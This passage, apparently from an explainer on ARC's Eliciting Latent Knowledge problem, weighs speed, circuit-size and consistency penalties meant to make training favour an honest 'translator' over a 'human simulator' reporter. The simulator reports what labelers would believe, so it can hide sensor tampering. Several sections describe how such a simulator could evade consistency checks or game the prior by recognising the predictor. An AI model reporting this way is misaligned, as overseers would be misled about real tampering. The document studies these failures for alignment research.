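In the pseudocode, the training program times the reporter on each question and uses that time as the penalty. In practice, developers would calculate the number of steps from the network's design, in a form gradient descent can use. The penalty only works if the reporter's parameters control how long it runs. An ordinary network does the same number of operations whatever it has learned, so developers would need one that can stop early or skip parts of itself.

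The penalty covers only the reporter's own steps. The predictor has to run anyway to make its forecast, so the reporter can read the results without penalty.

At first this proposal seems to fail in the same way as the penalty on length. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may mean doing a little work on many of them. The translator's running time then grows with the predictor's size, and a simulator whose running time stayed constant would eventually be faster.

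The predictor might have to be larger than that. Copying a labeler who answers in five seconds takes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations by the earlier figure, so a translator could do 500 operations on each of the 10¹³ variables before it used as much computation.

### What the translator can reuse

A best-effort simulator reasons for as long as doing so improves its answers, so its running time isn't fixed. The predictor has already found an explanation of the video in its own terms. The translator starts from that explanation, while the simulator searches from scratch for one in the human's terms. The translator therefore avoids all the computation that the simulator uses for inference.

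A reader of ARC's report asked why reuse wouldn't shorten the translator as well as speed it up. Christiano answered that reuse can shorten the translator by at most the length of the human's model, which is constant. But it can save up to all the computation spent on inference in that model, which grows as computers get larger.

In the running example, reuse saves at most a billion bits, whatever the size of the predictor. If a best-effort simulator uses a tenth as many steps per question as the predictor uses per forecast, and the translator uses 0.1 percent as many, the translator is a hundred times faster at every predictor size, so there is no crossing point.

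Hubinger restated the argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. For an infinitely large predictor, the simulator is faster than the translator because the human's model is so much smaller than the predictor's. But this may not be true of any predictor that people could build. No finite computer can do perfect inference in either model, so every reporter makes some errors, though fewer with more computation. For the same amount of computation, the translator should make fewer errors than the simulator because the predictor has already done much of the inference it needs.

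### When the training questions are easy

The weak point is the assumption that more reasoning keeps improving the simulator's answers. If a modest amount of inference in the human's model is enough to answer every training question, more inference doesn't help, so the simulator's running time stops growing while the translator's continues to grow.

The simulator only has to answer the questions in the training set. Adding harder questions may not help, because some, such as those involving encrypted messages, can be too hard for both the simulator and the honest translator.

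The translator also has to beat improved versions of the simulator. Christiano and colleagues require that translation save more time, for the complexity it adds, than any other change to the simulator. Hubinger expressed this as the loss or computation a change saves per bit it adds to the reporter's description.

The hundred detectors from the earlier example show how demanding this is. They took 10⁸ bits and cut the simulator's work from 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per question to 10¹¹, which saves 6 × 10¹¹ operations per bit. A translator of 10¹⁰ bits that answers in 10¹² operations saves about 6 × 10⁹ per bit, a hundredth as many. If training trades off time against length, it would add the detectors first. Switching to the translator would then save no time, because it needs ten times as many operations as the simulator with detectors.

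### Penalizing circuit size

Hubinger and Kate Woolverton agreed that penalizing computation was the most promising approach then available, and they found none of the entries in ARC's prize contest more compelling. They developed a version that penalizes the reporter for its size as a Boolean circuit, which is made of gates that each do one simple operation on bits, such as AND, OR or NOT.

A circuit has no loops, so a step that a program repeats a thousand times takes a thousand copies of the same gates. Circuit size therefore limits both running time and program length. A penalty on time alone would hardly affect a simulator that stores its answers, because looking up an answer in a table for thirty yes-or-no readings takes very little time, but almost any such table takes tens of millions of gates when built as a circuit.

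However, a penalty that counts every repetition removes one advantage of general methods, because a loop that runs a thousand times needs about as many gates as a thousand unrelated special cases. Hubinger considers the resulting tendency toward hard-coded answers a serious problem for all speed-based penalties, including this one.

Hubinger and Woolverton express the penalty as a prior, a probability assigned to each reporter before it sees any data. If p(f) is the probability of reporter f, its cost is

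c(f) = −log₂ p(f)

The circuit prior halves a function's probability for each additional gate, so it favors the translator over the simulator if the translator has fewer gates. Hubinger and Woolverton thought it unclear whether the translator would have fewer.

### Giving credit for information about the predictor

They then added a second term that rewards a reporter for containing information about the predictor. It is based on ARC's idea that the translator's dictionary also helps to describe the predictor. A simulator that uses the predictor's model of people, by contrast, shows only that the predictor contains such a model.

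Let M be the predictor, and let X, Q and A be the inputs, questions and correct answers in the training set. "f M X Q = A" means that reporter f, attached to M, answers every training question correctly. M′ stands for any predictor that might take M's place. The cost of a reporter is now

c\*(f) = c(f) + c(M′ = M | f M′ X Q = A)

The second term is the number of bits needed to pick out the true predictor from all those with which this reporter would give the right answers. Hubinger and Woolverton call the result the circuit distillation prior, since the term measures how hard it would be to distill M into M′, that is, to train M′ to reproduce M, when M′ already has to work with the reporter. They approximate it as

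c\*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − (size of the smallest M′ that makes f work)

The translator does almost no reasoning of its own. The answers must already be in the predictor, in the form in which the translator looks for them, so the smallest predictor that makes it work should be M itself. The last two terms cancel:

c\*(f⁺) ≈ c(f⁺)

The simulator needs only the part of M that models people, called H, since it gets the observations separately. Writing M−H for the rest of the predictor gives

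c\*(f⁻) ≈ c(f⁻) + c(M) − c(H) = c(f⁻) + c(M−H)

The translator therefore wins if

c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) + c(M−H)

A simulator with its own model of people does worse than one that reuses the predictor's model. It needs extra gates for its own model, and it gets no credit because it works with any predictor.

This condition is much easier to meet than the original one, because the translator can be almost as large as the predictor instead of having to be smaller than the simulator. If Christiano is right to hope that the translator always stays small relative to the predictor, the condition holds at every size and there is no crossing point.

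There is a complication when the translator is smaller than the predictor. Someone could build a fake predictor that works out what a human would say and writes that answer into the variables where the translator looks. The fake needs the human model, a simulator and a reverse translator, and together these may be smaller than M. Hubinger and Woolverton assume that the reverse translator is about as large as the translator. The fake then has c(f⁺) + c(f⁻) + c(H) gates, and the translator's total is

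c\*(f⁺) ≈ c(M) − c(f⁻) − c(H)

This is still lower than the simulator's total, by 2c(f⁻). Suppose, with invented numbers in trillions of gates, that the predictor has 100, its model of people 1 and the simulator 2:

| Translator | Smallest predictor that makes it work | Translator's total | Simulator's total | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 (fake) | 97 | 101 | translator |
| 50 | 53 (fake) | 97 | 101 | translator |
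| 99 | 100 (true) | 99 | 101 | translator |
| 150 | 100 (true) | 150 | 101 | simulator |

A plain penalty on circuit size would select the simulator in every row.

The first two rows depend heavily on the size of the reverse translator. If it took 25 trillion gates when the translator took 50 trillion, the fake predictor would have 28 trillion gates and the translator's total would be 122 trillion, so the penalty would favor the simulator. A reverse translator that small seems quite possible, because a translator has to recognize a diamond in any position and condition, while a fake predictor only has to produce one arrangement that the translator accepts as a diamond. The condition that Hubinger and Woolverton derived is therefore less certain to hold when the translator is much smaller than the predictor, as Christiano hopes it will be.

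### How a simulator could earn the same credit

A simulator could be designed to earn credit by failing on other predictors. For example, it could store the size of M and give nonsensical answers when attached to anything smaller. This earns full credit with very few gates under the approximate formula, but none under the exact formula, because about 2 to the power c(M) predictors have the right size and picking out the true one still takes c(M) bits. Hubinger and Woolverton suggest adding random gates to the smaller predictors so that a reporter can't detect how large they are.

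The simulator could instead store some of M's gates and check that they are present. Each gate it checks adds one gate to the simulator and one gate of credit, so the two cancel, but the checking mechanism still adds to the penalty. This trick defeated ARC's version of the idea, in which a reporter could recognize a predictor from a short description.

A more efficient check could undermine the penalty. A small circuit might recognize M from the results of a few computations, without examining most of its gates, and so need fewer gates than M−H. But its shortest description would have to be longer than that of M−H. Otherwise, "the smallest predictor that passes this check" would be a simpler predictor that fits the data, and training is assumed to find the simplest. Hubinger and Woolverton think a circuit with both properties would be hard to produce but can't rule it out. If one exists,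 the penalty favors the translator only if c(f⁺) is less than c(f⁻) plus the size of the check.

The credit also can't exceed the size of the predictor, so it doesn't help a translator that is much larger than the predictor. When size is measured by length, ARC's atom-level predictor has such a translator. Hubinger and Woolverton expect this to be much less likely with circuits. They don't say why, but one good reason is that a circuit without loops needs separate gates for each atom at each moment to simulate every atom, however short the laws of physics are.

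All of this describes what training should favor, but Hubinger and Woolverton left open how to make a real training process favor it.

### Comparing answers across situations

Another way to slow the simulator down is to check its answers to many questions against one another. A simulator treats each situation separately. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, it reports tampering only in that one. A person who compared the two answers might become suspicious.

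Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Across all plans, there is a 1 percent chance that the SmartVault stops the robber and a 1 percent chance that it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans include harmless-looking memory operations that help to corrupt the camera. The predictor correctly predicts that these plans lead to tampering 49 percent of the time, while the human still expects 1 percent.

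For these plans, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. The human model has two equally likely explanations for a safe-looking diamond, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25 percent of all cases and a successful defense in another 25 percent. It almost never reports both, whereas independent events would occur together in about 6 percent of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defense in 1 percent, with no such conflict between them.

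The strong negative correlation is a by-product of inference in the wrong model, and engineers could penalize it. To avoid the penalty, a simulator would have to account for how its answer fits with answers it might give in other situations. If engineers choose at random which answers to compare, the number of situations it may need to account for grows exponentially.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful but untrustworthy provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using a reasonable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate must tell a consistent story without knowing what the other has been asked. Working out that story can take more than exponential time, so telling the truth may be the easiest way to stay consistent.

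But a simulator may be able to get around the checks. It could start with the human's beliefs about the situation, find pairs of events that simulation would make suspiciously correlated, and shift its answers to offset the correlation without changing its answers about the video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth.

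Most of this work depends only on the human's model, except for finding out where that model is wrong about what the camera will show. In the example, the simulator has to account for the human underestimating how often the diamond will look safe. The obvious way to detect this error is to run the predictor on many plans, which takes a lot of computation if the predictor is huge.

ARC's answer is a third model of intermediate size. Suppose the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, and that a model's running time is proportional to its size. A cheating simulator that runs the intermediate model a million times takes 2 × 10⁶N steps. An honest translator that takes 0.1 percent as long as the predictor needs 10⁹N steps, so the simulator is still 500 times faster.

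A reader asked why a model only twice the size of the human's would correct most of the human's errors when the predictor is so much larger. The reply was that the predictor may not predict much better than this intermediate model, and that a rough idea of the error is enough to hide most of the correlation. The most suspicious correlations should also come from the human's largest errors, which even a slightly better model is likely to correct. This is plausible for the memory example, because a model can learn that certain plans usually lead to a safe-looking diamond without representing transistors at all. It is less plausible if the human makes a very large number of small, unrelated errors.

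Christiano and colleagues call their own reply "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give translation a large advantage. But they point out that the cheating simulator could appear more consistent than the translator, because people are wrong about some correlations and would find an honest report of those suspicious too.

Hubinger and Woolverton are less optimistic. They expect a simulator to imitate people on questions that people can answer and to answer everything else from an invented but consistent world. Training would then favor whichever consistent world was simplest or fastest to compute, which might not be the real one. They still consider the checks worth having, because inventing a world takes extra computation that the translator doesn't need.

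### What training already favors

Even without these penalties, training is biased toward some solutions, and recent theory connects this bias with both program length and circuit size.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that every learning method must start with some bias that its data can't justify. They favor programs that are short given the information already available. For example, *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has memorized the play. By this standard, a reporter's length should not include anything it can read from the predictor. They also see evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that gives more weight to shorter programs, however long they take to run. If so, ordinary training may favor the simulator when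 the predictor is large, and a penalty on computation would have to overcome that preference.

Some of the evidence comes from work by Mingard and colleagues, described in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). They randomly sampled the parameters of simple networks and recorded which yes-or-no functions the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions came up more often, and the choice of sampling distribution made little difference.

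Whether training charges for time as well as length seems to depend on the kind of network. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layers again and again. Developers commonly use weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero. Musat proved that if a function's shortest program has K bits, the smallest looped network that computes it has a size of about

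K / log₂ K

Size here is a sum over the parameters, scaled so that the smallest possible nonzero parameter counts as 1. The result holds for large K and for parameters stored with a fixed number of digits. As a rough illustration, a simulator of 10⁹ bits would have a size of about 33 million and a translator of 10¹⁰ bits about 300 million, so weight decay would favor the simulator. The formula doesn't include the number of times the network runs its loop, so a reporter of this kind could do a great deal of inference without any penalty.

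In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied residual networks, in which each layer has its own parameters and adds its output to a running total. Jacot defined a measure of the parameters that tracks the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function, so minimizing the measure comes close to minimizing circuit size. Jacot expects small circuits to do worse than short programs mainly on tasks where the running time is much larger than the length of the program. A simulator that uses a short program to run a long search fits this case, so residual networks should put it at a disadvantage.

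This suggests that developers should give the reporter a fixed number of separate layers and no way to loop. They should also be wary of letting it write out reasoning before it answers, since Musat notes that this is another form of looping.

The theory is too imprecise, however, to show whether the penalty would favor the translator or the simulator. Jacot's guarantee allows a circuit with as many gates as the square of the smallest circuit's gate count. If the translator had 10¹² gates and the simulator 10¹⁵, the guarantee would allow either, because it covers circuits of up to 10²⁴ gates. Jacot's measure also differs from ordinary weight decay. Both results concern the best possible parameters, and neither proves that gradient descent will find them. Searching directly for the smallest circuit is impractical because, as Jacot reports, no known method is much better than trying every possibility.

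### What the training questions would have to be like

Suppose a forecast takes 10²⁰ steps and the translator takes 10¹⁷. If the simulator takes 5 × 10¹⁵ steps on every training question, it is 20 times faster than the translator, so the penalty on computation favors it. Engineers then add some hard questions based on attacks that combine three vulnerabilities. For these questions, inference in the human's model takes 10²³ steps. The predictor has already identified the attacks.

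If the simulator works through the hard questions, its average time exceeds the translator's once about one question in a million is hard. But it can also skip that work and get those questions wrong. Suppose each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and λ is set so that 10¹⁷ steps add 0.01. Skipping the work then makes the simulator's computation penalty about 0.0095 lower per question than the translator's, so the translator has the lower total loss only if at least about one question in a hundred is hard. If λ is ten times smaller, that threshold falls to about one in a thousand.

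A small λ therefore makes the engineers' task easier but leaves less room for labeling errors. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator. Their proof assumes that all systems make the best possible use of what they know, so it leaves out the limits on computation that this penalty relies on. With those limits, training can still favor a translator despite some labeling errors, but only if the errors are rarer than the hard questions that the simulator gets wrong. In the example with the smaller λ, predictable errors in one label out of a hundred would be enough for training to favor the simulator.

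The hard questions must also draw on so many unrelated sources of difficulty that storing a shortcut for each would take more bits than storing the translator. A larger predictor needs a longer translator, so the number of sources required grows with the predictor's size.

Engineers must also know the correct answers, so they can only use attacks that people can devise and carry out. The human's model therefore contains the relevant facts, and the difficulty has to come from searching for the right combination of them. Christiano and colleagues left the design of such a training set to further research. One way to get more of these questions would be to give the labelers AI help, so that they could answer questions no unaided person could.

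## Do labelers with AI help become too costly to simulate?

An assisted labeler gets AI help to understand the situation before answering. If the assistants improve whenever the predictor does, the labeler improves too, and ARC can no longer assume that a simulator stays the same size and speed while the translator gets larger and slower.

Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to get better labels before they turned to penalties. People extend their models of the world by reading, arguing and experimenting, which the ARC report calls "doing science", and AI systems could do much of this work faster. ARC had in mind methods such as debate, where AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and amplification, where a person splits a question into parts and gives them to AI helpers, which may split them further. The smallest parts should be simple enough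 for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume these methods work well and the assistants report their findings honestly.

Assistants might run enough experiments on memory chips to discover the fact about transistors that the SmartVault's plan exploits. An operator who learned this fact could stage the attack and label it correctly. A simulator that used the labeler's original model would get the question wrong no matter how long it reasoned.

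ARC's counterexample is that gradient descent may find some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than science does. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might be much easier to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds the way it does. Engineers also have limited compute for building an honest reporter, so they can run only a limited amount of automated science. The bad reporter then does the best inference it can in the best model that people could come to understand with that much science. It matches every training label but still misses a theft that depends on something outside that model.

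### Does the person to be simulated grow with the predictor?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned ARC's premise in a comment under the report. He took "human imitation" to mean imitating a person who has learned as much from AI helpers as the computing budget allows. If the predictor gets more computation, the helpers should get more too, which would make the person more complex to imitate. The report made a similar point about running time, since a best-effort simulator reasons for as long as it can. Karnofsky asked why the point didn't also apply to description complexity.

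Christiano agreed that something similar applies to both. He gave two reasons for focusing on running time, but said they weren't differences in kind and that he didn't have very strong views.

His first reason was that engineers could plausibly keep producing harder inference problems, while description complexity might have a ceiling. The hundred camera vulnerabilities from the earlier example illustrate the difference. If checking for one takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and checking a combination takes about as long, the work grows as follows:

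| Vulnerabilities used in each plan | Possible combinations | Operations to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 10²³ |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 75 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The labeler's model contains the same hundred facts in every row. Better assistants could help an operator combine more vulnerabilities, so the problems could become harder as the predictor grew. A simulator that detects each vulnerability separately would avoid most of this difficulty, so the engineers would need attacks whose parts hide one another's traces.

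Assistants could make the labeler's model longer only by teaching people new facts, and there may be a limit to what a person can work out by doing science. Suppose this limit is 10¹² bits, a thousand times the earlier figure for the human's model. If the translator is still 0.1 percent as long as the predictor, the crossing point rises from a predictor length of 10¹² bits to 10¹⁵ bits, but it doesn't disappear.

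Even without a limit, the labeler's model would have to grow as fast as the translator. Suppose the labeler's model has 10⁹ bits when the predictor has 10¹² and doubles each time the predictor's length grows tenfold. When the predictor reaches 10¹⁴ bits, the labeler's model has 4 × 10⁹ bits and the translator has 10¹¹. Karnofsky's observation is correct in this example, but a penalty on length still favors the simulator.

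Christiano's second reason was that the assistants may not contain much knowledge that isn't already in the predictor. He often imagined that they share all their parameters with the predictor, since assistants with many separate parameters would generally take much longer to train. If they do share parameters, a simulator that can borrow from the predictor could use the assistants' knowledge without storing it again.

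A simulator has to be longer if it can't borrow the assistant's knowledge from the predictor. Suppose the assistant has its own parameters and its description is 1 percent as long as the predictor's. Training it might add only about 1 percent to the total computation, but a simulator that had to reproduce the whole assistant would be at least ten times as long as the translator at every predictor size. However, the labels probably depend on only a small part of what the assistant has learned, and the simulator can leave out the rest. An assistant this small may also fail to discover much that the labelers need.

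Using gradient descent to find knowledge for people might raise the limit on what they can learn. In imitative generalization, a speculative method that Christiano and colleagues also discuss, a model learns how people with AI assistants would make predictions if they changed their beliefs in a given way. Gradient descent then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, and the labelers adopt it. The labelers' model of the world could then keep pace with the predictor's, and the counterargument depends on this.

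The best-predicting model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could forecast the video but might not know how to tell whether the diamond was safe. ARC's researchers guessed that a penalty on running time wouldn't work by itself with assisted labelers, but that it might work combined with imitative generalization if engineers could keep producing more complex training data.

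### How much computation can go into a label?

Christiano expected that a fairly small number of high-quality labels would be enough to rule out bad reporters. Engineers could therefore use far more computation on each label than the reporter uses on each answer.

If each label takes a million times as much computation as one run of the reporter, 10,000 labels take as much as ten billion runs. In the earlier example, a translator takes 10¹² operations and a forecast takes 10¹⁵, so the labels would take 10²² operations, as many as ten million forecasts.

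The labels may still account for a small part of the project's total computation. If the predictor learns from a billion episodes, and each takes about three forecasts' worth of computation (one to make the forecast and two to work out how to adjust the parameters), its training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the labels add about a third of one percent to that.

ARC's researchers mentioned a figure of perhaps 10 percent of the predictor's cost for training the reporter. They thought that doubling this to 20 percent would do little harm to a developer's ability to compete, whereas changing how the predictor itself is trained could do a lot. If the engineers use the whole 10 percent on labels, they have 3 × 10²³ operations:

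| Number of labels | Operations per label | Equivalent in forecasts | Equivalent in translator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 | 300,000 |
| 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 | 3,000 |

ARC's researchers often imagined less extreme helpers, with 10 to 100 times as much computation time as the predictor. At 100 times, the same budget would be enough for three million labels.

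The labelers' time may run out first. At ten minutes each, 10,000 labels take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person. A million would take more than eighty people a year. AI assistants can do more work on each question as computers improve, but a person still has to read the result and decide.

A penalty on running time would rule out a simulator that repeated the whole labeling process. With 10,000 labels, it would take 30 million times as long as the translator. If the computation for each label grew in proportion to the predictor, this ratio would stay the same, so the simulator would never become faster than the translator. ARC's researchers accept that an AI can't simulate a person and helpers that are each as capable as itself, because this would take more computation than the AI has. They also say that assistants seem to make the bad reporter's task much harder and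 leave far fewer cases where it fails to report tampering.

### Predicting the verdict without repeating the work

But the reporter's loss depends only on the final answer. Suppose the labeler uses amplification and splits the question "Is the diamond safe?" into ten parts, and the helpers split each part into ten more, and so on for six levels. The lowest level has a million small questions, but the label is a single "yes" or "no", and a reporter that can predict it correctly doesn't need to answer any of them.

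Karnofsky sent ARC a rough proposal that depended on such guessing being hard. He wanted the AI to also build a much smaller "mini-model" to do the same prediction and reporting tasks. The large AI's loss would depend partly on how well the previous round's mini-model had done. The mini-model would be small enough for engineers to be confident that it was much less intelligent than the human supervisor, who might also have AI help.

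Karnofsky hoped that a human simulator would try to build a small human simulator and fail, because it would be much harder for a small model to imitate a larger model's reasoning than to reason about the world and translate its concepts. A direct translator would only have to compress what it had already built. He acknowledged that imitating the supervisor might not be so hard for a small model. ARC thought that its existing counterexamples covered the proposal.

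The weakness is serious because the small model only has to imitate the supervisor's answers. The proposal also assumes that an honest reporter can fit in a small model. If translation needs a long dictionary of unrelated patterns, as in ARC's worst case, a small model may be unable to store it.

Methods for training assistants often rely on the same shortcut. In iterated amplification, a person and many copies of an assistant answer questions together, and engineers train a new assistant to give the same answers directly. The new assistant then helps with the next round. The assistants improve in this way only if each new one learns to predict the result of a long process with a small fraction of the computation. The Alignment Research Center imagines a human simulator that tries to imitate the limit of this process, in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another.

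The counterargument is therefore in some tension with this way of producing assistants. It holds only if a model can imitate the labeling process well enough to produce good assistants but not well enough to produce a good simulator. The engineers could arrange this by making the last round, which produces the reporter's labels, much longer than the earlier ones, or by choosing questions for it on which the trained assistants do badly without help.

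AlphaZero, the game-playing system, learns in a similar way. Before each move of its training games, it searches through hundreds of possible continuations. It then trains its network to predict, from the position alone, which moves the search ranked highest and who won the game. The trained network can choose good moves without a search, but AlphaZero plays better with one. Predicting the result of a long search can therefore take very little computation, although the predictions aren't always right.

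A verdict should be easy to predict when most of the work behind it ruled out unlikely possibilities. If the assistants examine 75 million combinations of vulnerabilities and find no attack, a reporter that immediately guesses "safe" gives the same answer. A verdict should also be easy to predict when the decisive evidence is visible early. A small network can recognize a torn screen in one frame, even though two debaters might argue about it for hours.

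The answer is harder to predict when it depends on a step that leaves no outward sign. Suppose the thief has left an encrypted instruction in the vault's computer, and the assistants find the key by trying thousands of keys. The message says either "take the diamond" or "leave it". A reporter that doesn't do the search can learn only how often each message occurs, and if the two are equally common, it is wrong half the time. As in the earlier example of an encrypted text, the translator has an advantage if the predictor has already decrypted the message.

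A simulator that guesses the labelers' verdicts, like one that skips hard questions, can have a lower total loss than the translator if its errors are rare enough. Suppose again that a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and the translator's 10¹² operations add 0.01. If the translator makes no mistakes, a simulator that guesses in 10¹¹ operations has a lower total loss only if it is wrong on fewer than 0.9 percent of the training questions. Repeating the whole labeling process at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations would add 300,000 to the loss.

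The training questions therefore matter more than the average amount of work behind a label. In this example, training favors guessing if the assistants change the obvious answer on only one question in a thousand, even if they do a huge amount of work on every question, but it favors translation if they change the answer on one in twenty and no simple rule identifies which ones. The new argument that the Alignment Research Center asks for would also have to show how engineers can ensure that the complexity of the assisted labeler matters for predicting the training data.

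The same requirement applies to a penalty on length. A labeler may have learned a billion bits of new science, but if answering the training questions takes only a million of them, the simulator can leave out the rest.

### A series of better evaluators

AI help could also be one step in the series of increasingly careful evaluators that some prize entrants proposed. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth evaluator and supposes that the judgments eventually become correct. The engineers train on H(1) to H(N), where H(N) is the best evaluator they can use, but the reporter might learn to simulate some later H(M) who can still be fooled.

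One reader of ARC's 2021 report suggested starting with an evaluator who is very easy to fool, punishing the reporter severely whenever it deceives that evaluator, and then repeating this with slightly stronger evaluators. In the reader's numbering, an evaluator at human level would be H(100), and the reporter might learn never to deceive anyone after training with the first ten.

ARC's side replied that the reporter might instead extrapolate the series and answer as H(100) would, which would also give a perfect score in training. The reader objected that the reporter couldn't simulate evaluators it hadn't seen in training. ARC's side answered that capable models often learn to understand things that aren't in their training data, and that a proposal has to rule this out to pass ARC's worst-case test. The method might still produce an honest reporter in practice.

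Some proposals attach the number n to each label to keep the reporter from settling on one evaluator. The reporter then has to copy the mistakes of H(1) when the tag is 1 and those of H(2) when the tag is 2, so simulating H(M) throughout would give wrong answers. The engineers would later ask for the answer with a very high number, hoping to get the truth.

ARC expects the simplest successful reporter to model how the labels came about for each value of the tag n. If the training tags run from 1 to 20 and someone enters 1,000,000, the reporter may infer that the number is most likely a typing error and predict what an ordinary labeler would have written. The training data contains no answers from a millionth evaluator, because the engineers have no process that could produce one.

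Whether an untagged series of evaluators helps depends on where three cutoffs fall. Suppose the engineers can get labels from evaluators 1 to 5, simulating an evaluator takes less computation than translation up to evaluator 7, and every evaluator before 9 misses some tampering. A simulator of evaluator 5, 6 or 7 could then match all the training labels and run faster than the translator, but still be fooled by some tampering.

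The engineers could avoid this problem by getting labels from evaluator 8 on enough questions that evaluator 7 gets wrong, so that no simulator faster than the translator matches the data. Or they could reach evaluator 9, who is always right. Simulating evaluator 9 does no harm, because the simulator gives the same answers as an honest reporter, even though it gets them differently. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the same might be true of a simulator of people with enough AI help.

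ARC has reasons to doubt that engineers could get that far. If gradient descent learns some things much more efficiently than science does, evaluator 9 may take more computation than anyone has available. Another reader asked whether AI help would solve the problem if computation were unlimited. ARC guessed in reply that it still wouldn't without a lot more work, although the counterexamples would become stranger and less obvious.

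Engineers may also find it hard to tell which evaluator a project has reached. When evaluator 8 catches something evaluator 7 missed, they learn that evaluator 7 wasn't good enough. If evaluator 8 also misses a theft, it labels the diamond safe, just as it would if there had been no theft.

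## If simulation needs translation inside it, does the reporter become honest?

Harder read-out, harder inference and better-informed labelers all make simulation longer or slower, but translation can still be longer or slower than simulation. The counterargument would be much stronger if it didn't depend on the size of these increases. One version that doesn't is the claim that a simulator can't work without a translator inside it, so it always needs at least as many bits and steps as the translator alone.

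### The containment argument

ARC doesn't put the claim in this form, and the derivation that follows is new here. Let S be a human simulator that matches the training labels, and let C stand for a reporter's cost, in bits or in steps. The argument has three premises:

1. S contains a complete direct translator T and runs it on every question.
2. Costs add up, so C(S) = C(T) + C(E), where E is everything else in S and C(E) is never negative.
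3. The labels contain no errors, so S and T have the same loss, L.

The two totals that training compares are then

simulator: L + λC(T) + λC(E)

translator: L + λC(T)

The two totals differ by λC(E), which can't be negative, so the penalty never favors the simulator. A larger predictor may need a longer translator, but that adds the same amount to both totals, so they never cross. If the translator takes 10¹¹ bits and the human's model takes 10⁹, a simulator that contains both takes 1.01 × 10¹¹ bits. A simulator that needs only the human's model takes 10⁹ bits, so the penalty would strongly favor it over the translator.

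The first premise is the weak one. To predict what a labeler will say about the diamond, a simulator needs the labeler's evidence, such as the picture on the screen or the light that reaches an inspector. Even if reading out that evidence requires translation, the simulator translates only what the labeler would notice. The translating part alone would describe the picture but not locate the diamond. The simulator must therefore use at least as many resources as a translator for the evidence, but the alternative in training is a translator for the fact in the question.

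Sometimes the labeler's evidence includes the fact being asked about. If the question is whether the screen is on and the labeler is looking at it, the simulator has to determine whether the screen is on. But the labeler then knows the answer, so the simulator and the honest reporter both give it. They disagree only when the labeler doesn't know the fact, and in those cases the simulator doesn't need to translate it.

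Engineers might still try to force a simulator to contain the concept of a diamond. A length penalty applies to the whole program, so a single kind of training question that required the concept would be enough to force its inclusion. For example, engineers could have labelers pick up the stone and test it. But a labeler would notice that the stone is heavy, hard and sparkly, and a simulator can translate those properties without representing diamonds. A good enough fake would then fool the labeler, and the simulator would give the same wrong answer.

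### When labeling errors pay for the extra step

Suppose the first premise were true after all, so that a simulator is a translator with an extra step that predicts where the labeler will go wrong. The third premise then becomes important. If a fraction e of the labels contain errors that the extra step predicts, and each one adds 1 to the translator's loss, the simulator has the lower total when

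e > λC(E)

In the earlier example, 10¹² operations add 0.01 to the total. An extra step of 10¹¹ operations adds 0.001, so including it lowers the total overall once more than one label in a thousand contains a predictable error. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes the same qualitative point that the more human biases show in the labels, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict what people think.

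Labelers' random slips don't help the simulator, because it can't predict them any better than the translator can. Only errors with a pattern matter. For example, Friedl and colleagues mention an evaluator who infers hidden facts from an imperfect model of the world, which could describe almost any labeler.

The threshold λC(E) is an example of what Christiano and colleagues call a margin of error. They expect a method that favors the honest reporter on perfect data to also tolerate a small number of mistakes, and they suggest ways to stay within the margin. An AI critic could point out how a confident label might be wrong. If the labeler then becomes unsure, the engineers can drop the question, provided enough others remain. Learning from fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 are enough, the engineers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, but a billion labels would require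 a rate of about one in a billion.

Engineers may not have to check every label that carefully. If a handful of errors makes the difference between an honest reporter and a simulator, those labels should have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them by measuring that influence, then relabeling them or throwing them out. This seems most promising for isolated mistakes, because when labelers make the same mistake thousands of times, no single label has an unusual influence.

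### Penalizing variables that the predictor computes late

A simulator might contain a translator even if it doesn't need one. The labeler believes the truth on most training questions, so looking up the truth is a quick way to predict the label. One of ARC's penalties could encourage reporters to predict labels this way.

This penalty, discussed earlier with read-out, counts the computation the predictor used to produce each value the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own steps. Christiano and colleagues compare it to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the outputs that branch off early.

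The penalty on the reporter's own computation steps is still necessary. Without it, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and random choices, which come first, and redo the whole forecast without being penalized. In ARC's pseudocode, the reporter receives only the first part of the video, the actions, and the random numbers that the predictor used. To use a later variable, it has to recompute everything that leads up to it.

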